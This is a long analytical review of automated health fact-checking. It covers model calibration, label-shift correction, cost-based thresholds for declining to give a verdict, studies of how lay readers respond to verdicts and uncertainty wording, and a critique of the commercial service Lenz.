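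Language models are particularly unreliable when they cite papers from memory. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions and cite papers by their PubMed numbers, every number belonged to a real paper. According to Med-V1, however, 85.7% of the statements had no support in the paper cited. With ordinary reference styles, about half of the statements whose cited paper existed still lacked support. Checking only that a cited paper exists would miss these errors.

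Reversing the claims would be a more direct test for memorised verdicts. A model that has only learned to associate vitamin C and colds with "refuted" will probably give the same verdict for "vitamin C does not prevent colds", even though that claim is true. Researchers could also compare a model's accuracy on claims whose verdicts were published before and after its training ended, provided the two groups were similar in subject, difficulty and label mix.

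## Choosing when a system should say that the evidence is insufficient

A system can avoid a wrong verdict by declining to give one. To do this well, it needs an accurate estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right for the claims its users ask about. Many models overestimate this probability. A model trained mostly on true claims also overestimates the probability that a claim is supported when it is applied to a set with more false claims.

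### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the claims it labels "supported" with a probability of 0.8, 80% should be supported. To check this, researchers group verdicts by confidence (the probability of the chosen label) and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

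Deka and Singh measured the calibration of nine biomedical classifiers on their 1,752 health claims. The most accurate, a version of BioBERT, was given only the claims and no evidence. Its average confidence was 71%, but it was right on only 60% of the claims. Calibration error ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 across the nine classifiers. Among three BioBERT models that differed only in their random starting point, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.13, so a developer has to measure calibration on the exact model that users will get.

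The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant using a set of labelled claims. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which label ranks first. However, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found on image data that the rescaled probabilities can still systematically favour some labels. Adding a separate adjustment for each label greatly reduced this bias.

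### Correcting for a new label mix

Suppose a model is trained on BioASQ-7b, where 82.4% of the answers are "supported". If it has no useful evidence about a claim, its best estimate of the probability of "supported" is the training average, 0.82. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, that estimate is far too high.

The correction multiplies each label's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

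corrected probability = *p* × (new share / old share) / (sum of the same product over all labels)

For a claim that the model calls "supported" with a probability of 0.85, moving to an even mix gives:

supported: 0.85 × 0.50 / 0.824 = 0.52

refuted: 0.15 × 0.50 / 0.176 = 0.43

Dividing 0.52 by the total of 0.95 gives a corrected probability of about 0.55. The original 0.85 was barely above the training share, so the evidence had added little. With HealthFC-2's label mix, the result would be 0.66. Any output between 0.50 and 0.82 changes from "supported" to "refuted" on an even mix.

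The formula is exact only when the original probabilities are calibrated and the claims within each label are of the same kind as before. Consumers' questions differ from those of biomedical experts in more than their label mix, so the corrected 0.55 is an approximation.

The new label mix is often unknown, but a developer can estimate it from unlabelled claims. The procedure starts with the old mix as a guess, uses it to correct the model's probabilities for every claim, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), this also requires a calibrated and reasonably accurate model.

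A model that never trained on the task has no old mix to put in the formula. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, used the model's average output on a sample of unlabelled examples instead. They tested this on five non-medical datasets with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for options its user defines. The correction lowered the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, and had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples lowered the error much further. A company that can pay to have a few hundred of its users' claims labelled should probably do that first.

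### Why the correction can't add a third label

BioASQ-7b contains no claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI), so that label's old share is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Alexandari and colleagues exclude such a label. Even if a model can output the label, the correction can't recover it from a probability of zero, since zero times any ratio is zero. Jev gave the correct label a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of the test examples, depending on the dataset, and Iqbal and colleagues note that their correction can't repair those cases.

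A two-label model divides all its probability between "supported" and "refuted", so a probability near 0.5 is not a reliable sign of NEI. Given a few small, favourable studies of cat's claw, the model may well return 0.95 for "supported", and changing the mix of those two labels would not reveal that the studies are poor.

Training on NEI examples teaches a model the third label, provided their passages address the claim without settling it. Correcting the model's probabilities for a different label mix then works for all three labels. Deka and Singh's training set was 48% supported, 28% refuted and 24% NEI. Suppose a model trained on it assigns a claim probabilities of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30 for those labels. Corrected to HealthFC's mix, these become 0.28, 0.08 and 0.64, and the verdict changes from "supported" to NEI. The correction is doubtful here, though, because much of the training set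 uses NEI in a different sense from HealthFC.

A separate test of evidence quality could also supply the third label. It would rate the studies much as reviewers do with GRADE and return NEI if the evidence is too weak. This is the most direct approach, but models aren't good at it yet, judging by how poorly DeBERTa predicted HealthFC's levels of evidence. The remaining option is to decline when the model's confidence is below a threshold. This needs no NEI examples, but it catches only claims on which the model has low confidence.

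### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let *W* be the cost of a wrong verdict and *D* the cost of declining, in any unit. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. That is less than the cost of declining when:

*p* > 1 − *D* / *W*

If a wrong verdict is five times as bad as declining to give one, the system should give a verdict only when its probability of being correct is above 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The "supported" verdict from the BioASQ example meets this threshold at its original probability of 0.85, but not at its corrected probability of 0.55. On an even mix of supported and refuted claims, that model's original probability would have to be above about 0.95 for a "supported" verdict, but only about 0.46 for a "refuted" one.

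How much harm declining does depends on what happens next. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the general point that when a declined case goes to someone else, the output of the whole system is what matters. Declining does little harm if a pharmacist answers the question an hour later, but much more if the user turns to a web search that favours the treatment.

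The two kinds of wrong verdict can also have different costs. Let *A* be the cost of a false "supported", *B* the cost of a false "refuted", and *s* the probability that the claim is supported. With two labels, the system should answer:

"supported" if *s* > 1 − *D* / *A*

"refuted" if *s* < *D* / *B*

With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *D* = 1, it says "supported" above 0.90, "refuted" below 0.25, and declines in between.

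In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) also treat a false "supported" as the worst error, followed by a false "refuted". That order suits claims about treatments. For a claim that a supplement damages the liver, a false "refuted" is the more dangerous mistake, so one pair of thresholds can't serve every claim. They also set the penalty for declining to zero. Taken literally, this puts the threshold at 1, so the system would answer only when certain. In practice, they report results for a range of thresholds rather than deriving one from these penalties.

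With three labels, the expected loss from answering "supported" includes a term for unsettled claims. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.80 for "supported", 0.02 for "refuted" and 0.18 for NEI. Suppose also that a false "supported" has a loss of 10 if the claim is refuted and 5 if it is unsettled, while declining to answer has a loss of 1. The expected loss from answering "supported" is 0.02 × 10 + 0.18 × 5 = 1.1, so the system should decline. If the developer had dropped the NEI label, the same model would give "supported" a probability of 0.98, the expected loss would be 0.24, and the system would answer.

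### Error against the share of claims answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of claims the system answers. If the confidence scores are informative, the error rate among the answered claims also falls. Plotting that error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve is flat if the scores carry no information.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) provide the numbers for one point on such a curve in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine language models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and recorded two measures of confidence. The first was the number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote when asked how sure it was. The second was the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the answer letter it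 chose.

The written confidence figures did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Every model typically gave a figure of 90 or higher, whether its answer was right or wrong. The figures had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the token probabilities.

GPT-4o answered 89% of all the questions correctly. It was right on 98% of the questions where its token probability was above the best cut-off, and on 66% of those where it was below. These published rates imply that about 72% of its answers were above the cut-off. A system that declined to answer the rest would be wrong on 2% of the questions it answered, down from 11%, but two-thirds of the answers it withheld would have been right. If declining carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer a penalty of 5, the average penalty per question falls from 0.55 to about 0.35. If the penalty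 for a wrong answer were less than about 3, answering every question would give a lower average.

The best cut-off for GPT-4o was a token probability that rounds to 100%. A threshold of 0.8 from the cost formula would have accepted many of the answers that this cut-off rejects. The formula requires calibrated probabilities, but a cut-off chosen on labelled questions requires only that scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

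A system can have a low error rate on the claims it answers and still be of little use. If it declined 700 of HealthFC's 750 claims and got 49 of the other 50 right, its error rate would be 2%, the same as GPT-4o's above the cut-off. But if a wrong answer is penalized five times as heavily as declining, its average penalty would be 0.94 per claim, hardly less than the 1.00 for a system that always declines. Coverage can also hide an imbalance between labels, for example if a system answers most of the true claims and declines most of the false ones.

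Declining to answer doesn't make up for a weak model. About 30% of the answers from Phi-3-Mini, the least accurate model in the exam study, were above its best cut-off, and 18% of those were still wrong. GPT-4o was wrong on 11% when it answered every question. This is evidence against Abdaljalil and colleagues' conclusion that the method of declining matters more than the choice of model.

Their own results support it only weakly. In their system, a language model splits each claim into conditions, and a separate inference model, the same in every test, compares those conditions with the evidence. On PubMedQA, declining to answer the tenth of questions with the lowest confidence slightly raised the error rate for all six language models, from 44% to 45% in the best case. The error rate fell only when the system declined many more questions.

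On SciFact, the published scores are consistent with a test sample in which every claim had the same correct label. An accuracy of 0.395 on such a sample would give a macro F1 of 0.189, which matches the reported score, because F1 would be zero for the other two labels. The one label was probably NEI (not enough information), because a version of the system that skipped the evidence check and defaulted to a non-committal verdict scored 100%, while a version forced to give a definite answer scored zero. Such a sample can't show how declining to give a verdict affects false refutations of true claims.

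### Whether models decline when they should

Every exam question in Bentegeac and colleagues' study had a right answer among its options. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) made some medical questions unanswerable by using GPT-4.1-mini to find and remove the details that the answers depend on. They also added an option to decline.

Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that declining to answer was right for 77.55% of them. The model declined with a precision of 71.43% and a recall of 13.16%. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, where declining was right for 38 of them. If so, the model declined seven questions, five of them correctly, and answered 33 that it should have declined. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%, and even 27% would be poor.

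Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made almost no difference to how often models declined to answer. Qwen models declined slightly less often with their "thinking" mode on. Adding the option to decline raised the models' measured uncertainty much more than removing the crucial details did, which suggests that the models respond more to the list of options than to details missing from the question.

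Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction. This method uses labelled questions to find a cut-off, then returns the set of all answers that pass it, which should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. Adding an answer option can enlarge the set by itself, which may explain part of the result. A health fact-checker could use the same method and decline to give a verdict whenever the set contains more than one. The 90% guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the labelled ones, so it can fail if the mix of labels changes.

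Other studies also find overconfidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured a model's confidence by how consistently it gave the same answer. The best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were worse. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

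### Doubt in the model and doubt in medicine

The exam experiments test whether a model can detect that its answer might be wrong or that a question lacks details about the patient. Both differ from detecting that medical research has not settled a question. A model can have high confidence that a claim is unsettled, as it should when it returns NEI given Medizin Transparent's article on cat's claw. It can also have low confidence about a settled claim, for instance if its search missed the Cochrane review on melatonin.

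A better search could settle the melatonin question but not the one about cat's claw. If a system answers "insufficient evidence" to both, a traveller may conclude that nobody knows whether melatonin helps with jet lag. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), for example, has a single "uncertain" verdict, which it returns when it rates the evidence as insufficient for "confirmed" or "refuted".

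Low confidence doesn't reliably identify unsettled claims. Deka and Singh used entropy to measure how much their language models disagreed about each claim, with zero meaning that all the models gave the same verdict. On HealthFC, average entropy was 0.41 for supported claims, 0.73 for NEI claims and 0.82 for refuted claims. A rule that returned NEI whenever the models disagreed would therefore mislabel refuted claims at least as readily as it labeled unsettled ones correctly. The test included only 73 HealthFC claims, so the difference between the NEI and refuted averages could be due to chance. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), wrong answers and "unknown" answers to a set of medical questions both had lower confidence, so a confidence threshold couldn't separate them.

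High confidence can be misleading when a system lacks the evidence that would have changed its verdict. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that confidence thresholds controlled the error on familiar data but could not be relied on to do so after the researchers removed part of the evidence. A literature search that misses the one large trial on a treatment creates the same problem.

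Abdaljalil and colleagues separate the two kinds of doubt by letting their system either return NEI as a verdict or decline to give one. But their confidence score measures how strongly any sentence supports or contradicts part of the claim. If every sentence is neutral, NEI is the right verdict and the score is close to zero, so the system tends to decline instead of returning NEI. A better score would estimate the probability that the verdict is right, for all three verdicts.

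Scoring must also separate declined claims from NEI verdicts. If a tester counts every declined claim as NEI, a system that declines all 750 HealthFC claims gets the same 56% accuracy as one that always answers NEI. Adding a fourth column for declined claims to the table of counts prevents this.

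## How people without medical training read and act on a verdict

A wrong verdict harms a patient only if someone believes it and acts on it. The experiments described here used search results, AI answers, AI fact checks of political news and written summaries of research rather than a health fact-checker's verdicts, so they show only roughly what people would do with such a verdict.

### Search results and treatment decisions

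In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues asked 60 university students whether ten medical treatments work. According to Cochrane reviews, five help, including melatonin for jet lag, and five don't, including cinnamon for diabetes. The students could answer "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive".

Each student judged two treatments without any search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results. On some pages eight of the results supported the right answer, and on the rest eight contradicted it. The researchers also varied whether the first correct result appeared first or third on the page.

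A decision counted as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth. Every treatment had a settled answer, so "inconclusive" was always wrong, but it never counted as harmful, because the person would still have to look for more information.

| Search results | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly wrong, first correct result in third place | 23% | 41% |
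| Mostly wrong, first correct result in first place | 23% | 35% |
| Mostly right, first correct result in third place | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly right, first correct result in first place | 70% | 6% |

Students who saw mostly wrong results did worse than those who saw no results, even though two of the ten results were always correct. Whether the results were mostly right or mostly wrong clearly affected both measures, but the differences between first and third place could be due to chance.

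In the figures for individual treatments, misleading search results reduced accuracy most when the treatment didn't work. With misleading results, only 12 of 120 decisions about those treatments were correct (10%), compared with 23 of 60 (38%) without search results. Real searches can return similar results. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for treatment questions said the treatment helps.

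When a treatment didn't work, students who saw search results answered "inconclusive" 97 times and "does not help" 79 times. The researchers think people would rather call a treatment inconclusive than accept that it fails. A simpler explanation is that every page had results on both sides, which could make any question look unsettled.

The students were young, most studied engineering or mathematics, and they were only pretending to have the question. A patient with more at stake might search longer or be more eager to believe good news.

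### Fact checks and answers from AI

The best test of how AI fact checks affect readers used political headlines, not health claims. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact checks written by people, and others saw or could open fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

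ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Fact checks written by people widened the gap between readers' belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. When readers had to see ChatGPT's fact checks, the gap changed by −4.5 points (95% interval −10 to +1), so there was no detectable benefit.

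Readers' belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points. Their belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9 points (interval 2 to 16), so an "unsure" verdict may make a false claim more believable than no verdict. Two headlines are too few to be confident of this, but this result is the closest measurement here of how readers react when a settled claim gets a verdict of "not enough information" (NEI).

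In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested 192 American adults who had university degrees but no medical job. Each person read GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions, four of which it had answered wrongly, and then gave their own answers. Before answering, they could open the links in the AI's answer or search Google.

People who saw no information about the model's uncertainty agreed with 82% of its right answers and 47% of its wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Their own answers were right about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. A model that is wrong half the time is an unusually hard test, and people may check less when a system is usually right.

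Relying on an AI may also weaken people's own judgment. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which wasn't specifically about health, people judged claims 21 percentage points more accurately with an AI's help. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new claims right after a session had fallen by 15 points, mostly because they failed to recognize false ones. Their accuracy before each session didn't change significantly, so the loss may be temporary.

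### What each kind of error can lead to

The link between a benchmark's label mix and harm to patients is an inference. A test set without unsettled claims cannot reveal when a system wrongly labels such claims "supported". Users may believe these false verdicts, and some may act on them. The experiments above measured what people believed or said they would do, but did not track their treatment or health. The 2019 TREC Health Misinformation Track guidelines assume that correct information leads people to better decisions. The organisers planned to test this by showing people the competing systems' search results and recording their decisions.

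The cases below show what can happen when people believe something false about a treatment or a risk. None involved an automated verdict.

**An unsettled treatment called "supported".** Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student, had synovial sarcoma, a form of cancer. After conventional treatment failed, he found a hospital offering an experimental treatment through the search engine Baidu, apparently from an advertisement. Pogacar and colleagues recount that his family reportedly paid 200,000 yuan (about $31,000) for it. It didn't help, and a friend who used Google outside China later told him there was no scientific evidence that it would. He died in April 2016. The treatment may not have shortened his life, since the usual options had already failed, but someone who gives up an effective treatment for an unproven one could die sooner.

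**An unsettled claim called "refuted".** The clearest case is about a health risk rather than a treatment. In January 1994 Britain's Chief Medical Officer said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE, or mad cow disease, causes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, explains that this was true but misleading, because such diseases can take decades to appear and the lack of known cases therefore meant little. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had spread to humans. Cummings takes the public's dismay as a sign that many people had understood "no evidence" to mean "no danger". Anyone who understood it that way had no reason to avoid beef.

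For a treatment, the same error means patients go without something that works. A doctor who had taken the individual trials of the clot-dissolving drugs described earlier as proof that the drugs didn't work would have withheld a treatment that saves lives.

Labelling a settled claim "insufficient" seems the mildest mistake, and Pogacar and colleagues never count it as harmful. That is reasonable for melatonin, since a traveller can look further or put up with jet lag, but less so for benzodiazepines in alcohol withdrawal, one of their five effective treatments. Severe withdrawal is an emergency, and a family that waits for better evidence may wait too long.

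A verdict of "not enough evidence" can be dangerous when the evidence already refutes the claim. If a reader sees that verdict on the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19, it suggests that the cure might work, and someone desperate enough to try it could be badly burned or poisoned. The 9-point rise in belief that DeVerna and colleagues measured for false headlines suggests that some readers would take an uncertain verdict as encouragement, although participants in that experiment were not deciding whether to take a treatment.

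### Whether "not enough evidence" sounds like "does not work"

On a card titled *Absence of evidence does not mean evidence of absence*, Cochrane warns the public not to read "no evidence" as "no effect". Researchers still routinely make this mistake, according to a study described in Times Higher Education's *'Flawed' use of non-significant data 'killing further research'* (2026).

In an experiment with lay readers, though, the more common response to uncertain evidence was to think that the treatment might help. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) randomly gave members of the German public one of eight summaries about Oroxil, an invented tinnitus drug. The summaries differed only in how they described the uncertainty. They analysed answers from 1,588 people, who were asked to imagine that they had tinnitus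 and that other treatments had failed. The table covers four of the eight versions.

| What the summary said | Benefit proven | Possible benefit | Benefit unclear | Benefit unlikely or none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Studies show that it can help | 14.9% | 51.8% | 28.4% | 5.0% |
| It may help, but more research is needed | 9.8% | 53.4% | 28.5% | 8.3% |
| It may help, but few people took part | 8.4% | 51.8% | 31.4% | 8.4% |
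| It may help, but few people took part, the results may not apply to everyone, and the company left some studies unpublished | 6.2% | 47.2% | 36.9% | 9.7% |

Even when three serious weaknesses were listed, fewer than one reader in ten thought the drug probably or definitely didn't work, and more than half still saw a possible or proven benefit. Readers' intention to take it hardly changed, dropping from 3.32 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. Büchter and colleagues think readers don't separate the size of an effect from the quality of the evidence for it.

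Every version began by saying that the drug can or may help and gave the caveats later. The researchers suggest that a warning at the beginning might have more effect. A "not enough information" verdict with no favourable sentence before it could also give a different impression, but this experiment didn't test one.

Some readers think less of a treatment when they learn that the evidence for it is weak. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) cites two trials in which people told that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less, thought the measure less effective and were less likely to adopt it. This reaction is partly sensible, since weak evidence is a reason for less confidence, and it becomes a mistake only when readers conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

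Others find statements of uncertainty useless. *Evidence-based health information from the users' perspective* reports on test readers of information from IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical treatments. Their reactions to weak evidence ranged from incomprehension to disbelief, and one asked why the text included unconvincing results from small studies at all.

A fact-checker can reduce the ambiguity by ruling out both wrong readings. The blog Evidently Cochrane does this for bad breath treatments, explaining that nobody knows which works best, if any, but that this is "not to say none works". A fact-checker could likewise write that the studies of cat's claw for sore joints are too poor to tell whether it works. "No evidence that it works" is shorter, but readers may take it to mean "it doesn't work".

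That shorter wording is justified only under strict conditions. Cummings argues that people can reasonably take a lack of evidence to mean a claim is false if researchers have searched exhaustively and there has been enough time and study for evidence to appear. Her example is scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. Researchers concluded that it doesn't spread to people only after following Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in France for 15 years and reviewing the world's literature. An automated search that retrieves ten abstracts is far less thorough.

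### A word, a score, a level of evidence or quoted studies

Showing an uncertainty score with an AI's answer, an obvious way to tell readers more than a one-word verdict does, had little effect in one version of the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. A bar and a percentage showed how uncertain the model was about its whole answer. People who saw the score agreed with the AI 66% of the time, compared with 67% for those who didn't, and were no more accurate. They were only slightly less confident in their own answers.

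The scores may be to blame. They came from asking the model how sure it was, which tends to produce overconfident scores, as earlier results on medical exam questions showed. The researchers deliberately used typical scores instead of selecting good ones, so their result is a warning about the scores chatbots give now. Better calibrated scores might work better.

More detail didn't help either. When red shading in a second version showed the model's uncertainty about individual words, people agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and their accuracy stayed the same.

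A third version divided the answer into arguments for and against, each with its own score. Of the three, it is the closest to a fact-checker that lays out studies on both sides. People opened the AI's links for an estimated 32% of questions, down from 56% without the display, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Their accuracy was again unchanged. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". People can apparently treat an organised display of evidence as a substitute for checking. That would be risky with quoted studies, because a genuine quotation may support only part of a statement.

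A level of evidence works better when it is stated in ordinary language. Holst and colleagues ran parallel trials in the United States and Norway, with 995 people in the analysis. Participants read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses reduces the risk of catching COVID-19. Some versions described the uncertainty in plain language, some used the wording of the GRADE system, and some didn't mention it explicitly.

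Plain language roughly doubled the odds that readers understood that not enough was known, compared with no explicit statement (odds ratio 2.05, 95% interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE's wording was inconclusive (1.34, interval 0.79 to 2.28). Many people who read the plain-language wording were still confused. Among Americans who saw no margin of error, 37% of those who read that wording correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21% of those who read no explicit statement. In Norway, the figures were 53% and 42%.

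Büchter and colleagues suggest a stricter approach, in which health information presents an effect only if the evidence is of at least moderate quality and otherwise calls the benefit unclear. Readers would no longer have to interpret four levels of evidence quality. Most supported and refuted claims in HealthFC have a low level of evidence, so this rule would change many firm verdicts to NEI, possibly including the one on melatonin.

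They also cite a trial of drug information in which explaining what an uncertainty meant for the reader changed people's intention to take the drug by 12 to 19 percentage points. In an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, the wording "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect.

General warnings about AI affect people's trust in it without necessarily changing how well they use it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to read either the usual short disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of AI. Everyone then read the same prepared chatbot conversations on health topics such as diabetes and loneliness. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards specifically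 about health lowered it further.

Overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Participants who knew more about AI did gain confidence, but those who knew less mainly lost trust. Participants didn't have to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment can't show whether the lower trust protected them from errors or also put them off good advice.

### A service that publishes automated health verdicts

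Lenz is a commercial fact-checking service whose public library of verdicts has a health section. It describes itself as independent of the companies that make AI models. Users submit a claim and get a verdict with a score from 1 (completely false) to 10 (completely true), a short explanation and the sources.

According to Lenz's *How it works*, the full check takes a minute or two. Software searches the web and academic registers, and AI models use what it found to argue for and against the claim. Three more models, each from a different company, then score the claim separately. The median score determines the verdict, and two more models join if the three disagree. The labels are True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False. If the evidence doesn't settle the claim, the answer is "No Public Record" without a score, which Lenz explains doesn't mean the claim is false.

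That last answer is close to NEI as defined in HealthFC, but its name suggests that nobody has published anything. Poor trials of cat's claw have been published, so the name could easily mislead a reader.

Of the 20 verdicts on one page of the health section, ten were True or Mostly True, ten were False or Mostly False, and none was Mixed or No Public Record. Several were about claims that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that an adult usually has 206 bones, so the page isn't a fair sample of difficult questions.

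Four of the five claims labelled "Mostly False" look unproven rather than refuted. One is that cannabis lowers oestrogen levels in women, which scored 4 out of 10. According to the explanation, the available evidence "does not establish" this, and direct evidence from humans is limited. The others are that cannabis raises women's androgen levels, that silicone muffin trays release microplastics, and that red wine protects against radiation on flights. Medizin Transparent's reviewers might well have called all four unsettled. Readers can work this out from the explanations, but those who see only the label will probably think research has shown the claims to be wrong.

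A single score from 1 to 10 makes this confusion likely, because it combines the direction of the evidence with its strength. A 5 could mean that a claim is half true, that good studies conflict or that the studies are poor. The labels for the scores have also changed. In June 2026 Lenz called scores of 1 to 3 "False" and 4 to 6 "Misleading", but in the later health library 3 and 4 are both "Mostly False".

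Lenz compares models and prompts on "internal evaluation suites", but its account of the method gives no accuracy figure, no error rates for true and false claims and no label mix. Lenz reports that five leading models were not unanimous on 63% of 997 claims. That is a good reason to ask more than one model, but it doesn't show how often the panel's verdict is right. Lenz's terms of service don't guarantee accuracy, apart from a warranty on qualifying verdicts.

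The verdicts now appear to be fully automated. In February 2026 Lenz stated that an editor independently reviewed every claim in its library, but it didn't mention an editor when it later described the process. Other companies can connect the service to their own software that publishes or blocks a text depending on the verdict. In that case the person affected may never see the explanation.

In *How AI can help fact checkers* (February 2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact explains that it uses AI to find out who is claiming what and whether two claims mean the same thing. It never uses AI to judge whether a claim is true, because it considered no model reliable enough. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a service that now lets models make that judgment should publish the error rates that would justify it.
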